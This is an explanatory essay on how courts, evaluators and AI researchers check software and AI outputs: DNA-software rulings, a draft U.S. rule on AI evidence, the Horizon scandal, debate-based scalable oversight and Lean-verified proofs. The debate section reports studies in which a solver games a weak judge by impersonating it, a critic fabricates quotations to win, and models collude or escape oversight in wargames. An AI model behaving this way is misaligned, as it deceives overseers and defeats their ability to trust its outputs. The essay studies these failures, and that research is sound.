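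The defense could also have run its own tests on a computer that the government offered. The defense had the algorithm, which is the procedure the program follows, and a log of code changes, including bug fixes. Bove described the code itself as "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax" that puts the algorithm into effect. He wrote that it was enough for testability that challengers could try to show that TrueAllele does not work as Perlin had described.

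Anderson also argued that keeping the code from him was unfair. Bove took the concern seriously but answered that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device". The hearing is meant to decide whether evidence is reliable enough for a jury, and other rules govern what the defense can collect. Prosecutors must disclose the basis of their experts' opinions and any evidence they have that helps the defendant. A judge can also exclude an expert who stonewalls under cross-examination. Given those protections, Bove refused to allow what he called a "fishing expedition" through the code.

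These protections may not cover the code. Prosecutors' duties apply to what the prosecution team has, and even the government laboratories that use TrueAllele don't have its code. Bove did not say whether Cybergenetics counts as part of the team. A subpoena like the one in Ellis's case goes directly to the company, but Bove didn't include subpoenas among the protections he listed. He noted only that his court had never had the chance to review the Ellis ruling. A future defendant could therefore still try a subpoena, preferably for less than the whole program, since Bove criticized Anderson's request as a "blanket demand".

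The two courts faced partly different questions. Fasciale had to decide what a defendant may see before a hearing ends. His state had unusually broad disclosure rules, and its supreme court had already ordered a review of the Alcotest's code. Bove had to decide whether evidence was inadmissible because the defendant had not seen the code. A judge could, without contradiction, order disclosure and hold that the evidence is admissible without it.

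But they disagree about how much someone can learn about a program from the outside, and Fasciale has the better argument. The algorithm doesn't show whether the programmers implemented it correctly. The change log lists only the faults that the company has found. Tests with known answers can catch a result that supports the wrong conclusion, but they are much worse at catching one that overstates the strength of the evidence.

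Suppose the correct likelihood ratio for a contributor is 2 million and a fault raises it to 2 billion. The program still passes the test, because both ratios correctly include the person. In a real case, the error could decide the verdict. If the other evidence put the odds that the suspect contributed at 1 to 10 million, the correct ratio would raise them to 1 to 5, so the suspect probably did not contribute. The faulty ratio would raise them to 200 to 1 in favor.

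Fasciale overstated the point when he wrote that without the code, nobody could realistically find that a program implements its science properly. A comparison with other programs might expose an error of that size, and people who repeated STRmix's intermediate calculations found most of its known faults. Still, almost any program that takes an input and gives an answer would meet Bove's standard of testability. Even a language model would meet it, because anyone can ask it questions whose answers they know.

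### A draft rule for AI evidence without an expert

In the TrueAllele cases, the defense could at least question Perlin, but AI evidence may also reach a court without any expert. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, has studied this problem for three years. In the committee's latest report, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Furman gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. He explains that it is unclear whether Rule 702 covers such a witness, because the rule governs expert testimony.

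The committee proposed a new Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025. The draft covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Like expert testimony under Rule 702, such evidence would have to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. When the committee first agreed to work on the rule, its examples of the evidence it would cover included a program's conclusions about DNA samples, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024).

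The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. Others objected that Rule 702 was written for human experts, and that judges would have to adapt its terms to machines. The criminal defense lawyers' association, NACDL (2026), asked the committee to pause because the technology was changing quickly.

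Commenters also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. Some wanted to wait and see how AI developed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some feared that the rule would encourage this practice by giving parties a way to do it. In Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth answers that "the status quo already allows this".

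In May 2026 the committee considered several new versions and preferred one that met some of these objections. That version replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", a judge could accept other proof instead. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

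Under a draft note to the rule, judges should ask whether the system keeps records that would let someone reproduce or audit its output, whether groups independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether those groups and the opposing party have access to it. A lack of access would count against reliability, whereas Bove treated access to the code mainly as a question of discovery, separate from reliability. But the rule would not have applied to Anderson, because Perlin, the company's founder, testified. A company could therefore face harder questions about access if it sends no expert to testify.

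### When nobody can explain the answer

The most important part of the note for AI concerns systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. The committee attributes this to a machine having "developed the ability to program itself", which is misleading because people write the procedure that trains a model. Still, people usually cannot fully explain a large language model's answers.

According to the note, if nobody can explain the process, a judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party may overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The general rule would exclude most evidence from language models, but this exception could let much of it back in, depending on how closely judges examined the studies.

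There is a good case for allowing the second route. Courts accept breath tests largely because the machines read known samples correctly, and a well-tested system that nobody can explain may be more accurate than an expert who explains everything. But whether an error rate is low enough depends on how the system is used. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches two different people in 1 of every 100,000 comparisons. If the police compare a photograph with one suspect's and get a match, the match is strong evidence. If they search 10 million driver's license photographs, they should expect about 100 wrong matches and, if the right person has a license, one correct match. The same validation study supports both uses. The committee warns judges about using a system for a purpose its makers did not intend, but the makers could have intended both of these uses.

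Some AI evidence has no measurable error rate. Furman's report gives the example of a program that judges how similar two works of art are. Measuring its error rate would require pairs of works with a known correct answer, but in a copyright dispute the similarity of the works may be what the jury has to decide. Testers could measure how often the program agrees with experts or past verdicts, but those experts and verdicts may be wrong.

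A party that got its evidence admitted under the rule might still present it to the jury without an expert. The other side would then have nobody to cross-examine, though it could bring its own expert or show that the system had given inconsistent answers. The draft note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a result is reliable just because a machine produced it. That warning wouldn't help jurors decide how much weight to give the result, even if they took it seriously.

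The committee decided in May not to publish the new version for comment yet. It wanted technology experts to examine the draft in the fall and help decide whether the courts needed a new rule at all. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the delay meant no version could take effect for more than three years.

The committee's October 15 meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, AI fabrications that pass for real recordings (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). A lawyer from OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect there ever to be a scientific method for detecting AI images. A separate draft rule covers deepfakes, because they raise the question of whether evidence is genuine, while Rule 707 is about whether a machine's conclusion is reliable. Rule 707 is still a draft, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges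 Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

### England's presumption and the Post Office

American law requires a party offering expert evidence to show that the evidence is reliable. Courts in England and Wales instead presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to show that the computer behind their evidence was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it.

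At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the people who ran the branch for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, it and other prosecutors won more than 900 convictions in cases involving Horizon. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled in a civil case that faults in the system could make it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, in large part because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew about the system's problems. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

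Branch managers could challenge Horizon despite the presumption, but to overcome it they needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could provide it. Anderson faced a milder form of this problem. The government had to prove that TrueAllele was reliable, but once it had presented its studies, Bove dismissed the concerns about coding errors as speculation because the defense could not point to a specific error.

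In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It suggested excluding some kinds of evidence, such as breathalyzer readings, from any reform. The first draft of Rule 707 has a similar exemption for simple scientific instruments. This saves courts from hearing an expert on every thermometer, but both exemptions share a difficulty: a device can seem simple until someone reads its code, as happened with the Alcotest breathalyzer.

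### What outside evaluators of AI companies can publish

An AI developer's customers and critics usually can't ask a judge for access, so they see what the company chooses to show them. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, received unusually good access from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

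Readers can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers move faster. Like Ellis's experts, METR could examine secret material but not show it to the public. NIST's reviewers had declined to examine DNA laboratories' data on similar terms.

METR's work suggests that such an arrangement can still be worthwhile. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator who had seen only published material would have found it much harder to challenge the company on that point.

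In Pickett's case, a judge had the final say on what the company could keep secret, whereas Anthropic made that decision about its own evidence. It may have had a good reason, since details of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous in other hands. But the same details could help its competitors, and a reader who sees only the redaction can't tell which concern led to it. Anthropic could reduce the need for trust without publishing more by giving a second outside group the same access and letting it report whether it agrees with METR.

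## Challenge by an opposing expert

An opposing expert works for the side that the result harms, and so has a reason to keep looking after a neutral tester would stop. An outside evaluator such as METR lacks that reason, because it loses nothing if a company's claims turn out to be true. A neutral tester also picks a broad range of samples and reports how well a program did overall, while an opposing expert looks for the samples on which the program does worst.

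An opponent can also question the people who built the system. In New Jersey's Alcotest case, the company's programmer revealed the formula for aging fuel cells in testimony, after two outside firms had read the code and missed it.

### Tests that the defense designs

Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, propose letting the defense choose how to test a forensic program. They point out that defense lawyers are the only people in the American system with a duty to attack the prosecution's evidence. They object that a good average in a validation study can hide a group of cases in which the program always fails. They imagine a DNA program that is right about 99% of mixtures and wrong about the other 1%. If the defendant's mixture is in that 1%, the program will be wrong about it.

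Their test has a simple formal statement. Let A be the program and Q a kind of input, such as two-person mixtures with little DNA. (Strictly, Q is a probability distribution over inputs.) The result of check(A, Q) is Pass if the program does well enough on inputs of that kind, and Fail if it doesn't. The defense picks a family F of relevant kinds, and the program passes the whole test only if

check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

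The program's worst result therefore decides the outcome. In the paper's example, the evidence is a two-person mixture with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, in which one person probably left two to four times as much as the other. The defense tests the program on three groups of two-person mixtures:

- mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA
- mixtures that a laboratory analyzed on equipment from the same manufacturer
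- mixtures in which one person left two to four times as much DNA as the other

To build these groups, the defense would collect data from existing validation studies and select the samples that resemble the evidence. It would then choose a measure of performance, such as the rate of false inclusions, and a pass mark.

A program might pass on all three groups and still fail when a small amount of DNA and unequal shares occur together. The defense can test for that by matching several features at once, but each added feature leaves fewer mixtures to test. NIST researchers compared STRmix and EuroForMix on 428 mixtures from a public collection. If each of three features ruled out three-quarters of the remaining mixtures, only about seven would be left. Even if the program handled all seven correctly, its true failure rate on such mixtures could be as high as 35%.

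Abebe and colleagues answer that a program fails the check if there are too few samples to measure its performance with confidence. But Gissantaner had no study showing that STRmix fails on small contributors, and Sutton counted that against him. The paper's rule fits the government's burden of proof better, but it would exclude a lot of sound evidence until laboratories published more data.

Letting the defense choose its tests also creates a risk of false alarms. If a sound program has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks, it will fail at least one about 64% of the time. The defense could reduce this risk by setting a stricter standard for failure and naming the groups it will test before it sees any results. Prosecutors could still object that a test was irrelevant or that the defense had picked only known failures. Abebe and colleagues leave open how a court should settle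 such a dispute.

### What Anderson's defense could have tested

Anderson's lawyers could have run a test of this kind with the computer and about 27,000 profiles that the government offered them. According to Bove, the offer also included the profiles from the gun and from Anderson, and the defense had records of tests on the program's two main parts. One part separates a mixture into individual profiles, and the other calculates the likelihood ratios.

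The simplest test would have been to rerun the gun mixture with different settings. Cybergenetics treated it as a four-person mixture, so the defense could have tried assuming three people and then five, repeating each run to see how much the answer varied. If the ratio had dropped from 11.5 trillion to a few thousand, a jury would have had good reason to doubt the first figure.

Bove doesn't say whether each of the 27,000 profiles came from one person or from a mixture. If each came from one person, the defense could have compared them all with the gun mixture. At the rate in the Virginia study, about one of these 27,000 strangers would get a ratio above 1. A program whose probabilities are right should, on average, give a ratio of 1,000 or more to at most 27 of them. Several hundred ratios that high would have been strong evidence that TrueAllele's model did not suit this mixture.

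If the profiles included mixtures from known people, the defense could have chosen those most like the mixture from the gun. If each calculation took a day, one computer running one at a time would finish about 30 in a month. If all 30 succeeded, that would support a failure rate below about 10%, so even a test of that size could expose a serious weakness.

In its account of the case, Cybergenetics writes that the defense "refused to test" the software, and adds, "Scientists test, advocates argue." If the defense did refuse, its complaint about access is weaker. Bove confirms only that the defense had the opportunity to test, and neither he nor the company gives the defense's reasons. Testing was also risky for Anderson, because confirming the ratio would have left his lawyers with less to argue.

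### Time, money and expertise

Many defense teams never get as far as such an offer. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defenders' offices, which represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer. (Jin had also worked on the proposal for adversarial testing.) They cite a survey in which almost three-quarters of county offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 misdemeanors or 150 felonies per lawyer per year. Some defenders in New Orleans had so many misdemeanor cases that they could spend only seven minutes on each client.

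Some lawyers didn't realize that software had produced the DNA result in their case because they didn't recognize the wording of the laboratory's report. Those who did realize it often wanted a new run with a different hypothesis, such as that the defendant's brother had contributed DNA, and had to ask the police laboratory for it. One interviewee said that laboratories often told prosecutors about such requests and sought their permission, which could reveal the defense's strategy. Two others had never had trouble consulting their local laboratory.

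Defenders had trouble finding and paying experts. Many people who know the software well work for the companies that sell it or the laboratories that use it, and the few independent specialists had more requests than they could take. One defender could not pay an expert until the end of a case. Another interviewee described a nondisclosure agreement that, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent. Offices with their own technical staff had a much easier time, and one defender called the difference "night and day".

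Several interviewees said that when they came close to a serious challenge, the prosecutor or the company withdrew the evidence, or the prosecutor offered an unusually good plea deal. A lawyer has to put the client first and will usually accept, so nobody finds out whether the software was wrong.

These withdrawals also distort the record that later judges rely on. Suppose the defense finds a serious problem in 10 of 100 cases, and prosecutors withdraw the evidence in all 10. If judges admit the evidence in the other 90, the software appears to have a perfect record. Bove's count of cases in which judges had admitted TrueAllele evidence leaves out any challenge that prosecutors avoided by withdrawing the evidence.

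Jin and Salehi did not interview prosecutors, laboratories or software companies, and their 17 interviews can't show how common each problem is. But there is a public, dated record of what happened in one New Jersey case when a defendant couldn't get experts paid.

### The challenge to New Jersey's new breath machine

By 2023, New Jersey was replacing the Alcotest 7110, the machine in *Chun*, because Draeger had stopped making it and some spare parts were no longer available. The replacement was the Alcotest 9510, whose code defense experts had criticized in Washington State. In January 2023 the state asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to decide for all the state's courts whether the new machine was reliable, and put forward nine drunk-driving cases in which defendants had challenged it.

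The Supreme Court of New Jersey took up one of the nine, Colleen Cunningham's. Its May 1 order, *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* (2023), appointed an appeals judge, Richard Geiger, to hear experts and report on the machine on an accelerated schedule. Prosecutions that depended entirely on a 9510 reading had to wait until the court ruled, but prosecutors with other evidence, such as an officer's observations of the driver, could go ahead without the reading.

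Within three months, the two sides were arguing about money. In July 2023, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's final order, *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025), Cunningham asked the state to pay for her experts and for daily transcripts of the hearings. She argued that the state had chosen to seek a ruling that would apply to everyone and that she was the named defendant "by mere happenstance". In *Cassidy*, the case about the skipped thermometer, the court had made the state pay for a defendant's experts.

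Geiger agreed with her in August, and the state appealed. It replied that the defendant in *Cassidy* had been poor and that the case had involved alleged police misconduct, and said neither was true here. It also said that paying would give it "an untenable conflict of interest", because it would have to oversee decisions about which experts the defense hired and how many. In October the supreme court canceled Geiger's order and told Cunningham she could apply to the Office of the Public Defender, which found her ineligible.

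Cunningham tried again in June 2024. Geiger refused in July and again in August, and Cunningham returned to the supreme court in September. In July 2025, the court ordered the state to pay for the transcripts but not the experts. It rejected a last request in August, and Cunningham then withdrew her challenge.

None of the other eight defendants had asked to take her place. Lawyers in the case suggested continuing without a defendant, bringing the others back, or having the court hire experts itself. The court found none of these workable and said all would cause further delay. On December 19, 2025, it dismissed the case and let the waiting prosecutions proceed, more than two and a half years after stopping them. It did not rule on whether the 9510 is reliable. Individual defendants can still challenge the machine at their own expense.

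A challenge like this benefits far more people than the one who pays for it. Suppose the experts cost $300,000 and the result affects 10,000 drivers. Split equally, that is $30 per driver. But it would make no sense for one driver to spend $300,000 to fight a fine and a suspended license. The state reasonably worried about a conflict of interest, since a party that pays its opponent's experts may want a say in choosing them. An independent office with its own budget could have avoided this conflict. New Jersey's Office of the Public Defender was such an office, but its rules excluded Cunningham because she wasn't poor enough.

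### Two AI systems arguing before a weaker judge

Some AI researchers want to train an AI system to serve as the opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called *debate*, in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's gain is the other's loss, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

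Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. One AI system, Alice, answers Alaska, and another, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to compare every destination, because each system has a reason to raise the most important point that the other left out.

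Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, too many to count for a judge who can only add, subtract and test one number at a time. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499, and has to say how many of them are below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, she is claiming 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split her count for it in the same way. They can keep repeating this because, each time, at least one of her two counts must be wrong. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks Alice's claim about it by testing whether it is prime.

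The general result comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Let H be a quick procedure that the judge can carry out, with a result of 1 for yes and 0 for no. A judge who checks the answer x of a single system can settle a question q of the form

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1

With an opponent who may give any reply y, the form becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

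Each further turn in the debate adds another layer of problems that the judge can settle. If longer questions can have longer debates, the judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because the proof assumes perfect play. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and finding out might take an enormous calculation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially more.

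### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano describe a harder problem in *Debate update*, which they found when they tried debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Prime numbers again provide an example. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Alice says that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. A standard test can quickly show Bob that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time. He has to guess a range and will almost certainly guess wrong. (Here the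 judge could run the same test, but many questions have no such shortcut.)

The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there must be a mistake somewhere, since Bob could say that about a correct argument too. Anderson's defense faced a similar difficulty when it argued that TrueAllele's code must contain faults but could not point to one that mattered. However, a single false range invalidates Alice's argument, while most software faults would leave a likelihood ratio unchanged.

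In *prover-estimator debate*, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice still breaks the question into smaller claims, but Bob gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to pick out the false one. In the example, he could give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. Those chances add up to one false claim, which is enough to defeat Alice. She can't show that he misjudged any particular range, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

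If Alice hides an error again in the next round, Bob's probability will be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims. With 100 claims, he will be off by at most 1 in 10,000 on each claim and 1 in 100 on all of them together. This is a mathematical result about idealized debaters. Real AI systems would also have to learn to give well-judged probabilities.

### Experiments up to 2025

In a small first experiment, two systems debated which digit an image showed by revealing a few pixels to a weak image classifier. Irving and colleagues report that, with six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

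Later researchers used written questions and compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate. But the comparison gave debate an advantage, because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. When people played the consultant, many of the judges' mistakes occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

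In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, when researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without help. Some of the benefit in the earlier study probably came from debaters quoting the hidden text.

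Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to catch or resist the other, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 1 game in 11. A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability, though, and in debate this difference helped the overseer. More capable models were better judges but did not win more debates, because their opponents improved as well.

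Engels and colleagues then modeled a chain in which each trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 59% of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
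|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden traitor in a group) | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame about an AI trying to escape | 9.4% |

Debate did best by far, but it would still fail almost half the time, and success rates fall further for stronger systems. The calculation also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

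### Results from 2026

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an opponent helps. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Unlike in the older experiments, the researchers did not assign answers for the models to defend. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

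In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can check both conditions before they rely on a critic.

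Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%.

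The human result is encouraging, but the judges still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 507 participants were also split across five experiments, so each result depends on far fewer people. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debaters can also win without better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. That is about half the 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues found, though on a different task. Liu and colleagues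 used only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, but training could produce more effective tricks.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied the effects of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

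They then also trained the same model as a critic. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The solver's highest accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and its accuracy no longer fell as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Preventing the decline matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who lack an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

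The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers limited their length. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims.

### What each opponent stands to gain

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate training to stop an AI system from sabotaging a company's research. They would have to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The bluffing critic was winning by making things up, which suggests that skill at debate may not mean honesty.

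Like a trained critic, a defense expert works for one side, but the expert testifies under oath and faces cross-examination, and a judge can exclude a witness who stonewalls. A trained critic has only the incentives its training gives it. Kenton and colleagues instructed theirs to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one, and late in training it rarely conceded. Developers could use a short program to check whether each passage the critic quotes appears in the solution, and penalize the critic during training if it doesn't. False claims about the mathematics are harder to penalize, because someone has to recognize them first.

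Questioning is also less useful with an AI system. Draeger's programmer could explain the code because he was responsible for it, but a language model may not be able to report how it reached an answer. In early tests by Elasky and colleagues, letting the judge ask questions between rounds made no significant difference.

An AI critic would avoid the problem that ended Cunningham's challenge, because once it exists, each use takes only computing time. It also has no client who would do best to settle early. But the company that trains the critic will often be the one whose model is being examined, and New Jersey said it would face the same conflict of interest if it paid for Cunningham's experts. In the Google DeepMind experiment, one model was both solver and critic, so the critic probably shared many of the solver's misconceptions. An outside group with its own budget could choose and train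 the critic instead, if the company gave it enough access to the model.

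## Answers that come with a checkable proof

If an AI system writes its argument as a machine-checkable proof, a small trusted program can verify every step, so no judge or opponent has to spot a false one. Nobody has to trust the system or understand how it found the argument. In 2026 AI systems produced hundreds of these proofs, many for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

### How Lean checks a proof

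A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A person or an AI system writes a statement in Lean's formal language and then a proof of any length. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, and accepts or rejects the proof.

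LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives the simplest example:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The statement is 1 + 1 = 2, and the proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means both sides have the same value. The kernel computes 1 + 1, gets 2, and accepts the proof. If the statement were 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel would reject the proof.

A proof can also cover infinitely many cases, which no set of known-answer tests can do. Take the claim that the whole numbers from 1 to *n* add up to n(n + 1)/2. It is true when *n* is 1, because both sides are 1. If it is true for some *n*, adding the next number gives

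n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

which is the same formula with n + 1 in place of *n*. Those two steps prove the claim for every *n*.

Heimdahl and Matthews's faulty program adds up these numbers correctly until the total is too large for it to store. It would pass any number of tests on small values, but nobody could write a valid proof that it works for every *n*.

Longer proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that Hales says contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines. People used to translate proofs into formal language by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

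Nobody will or needs to read all 13 million lines of code, but a computer has to process them. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes looking at the code at Anthropic's request. The mathematician's own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the check succeeded.

### The 722 manuscripts

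In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* puts the papers at 249 pages.

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, on 372 problems. Those problems were less than 10% of the ones it had given the model, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's notes warned that results without Lean code might contain errors.

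The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof or correct a statement, the Chinese outlet 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

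The withdrawals by themselves are weak evidence for Lean. They all came from one mistake, and because 55% of the manuscripts had no code, a random mistake would more likely than not have fallen among those. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted a hypothesis about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Anyone can check a proposed solution by filling in the values. Finding one by trying every combination can take 2ⁿ attempts, which is more than a quintillion for 60 variables.

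The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999, says that no method can do fundamentally better. More exactly, there is a fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm needs time 2^(cn). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm, leaving aside smaller factors, takes time

2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

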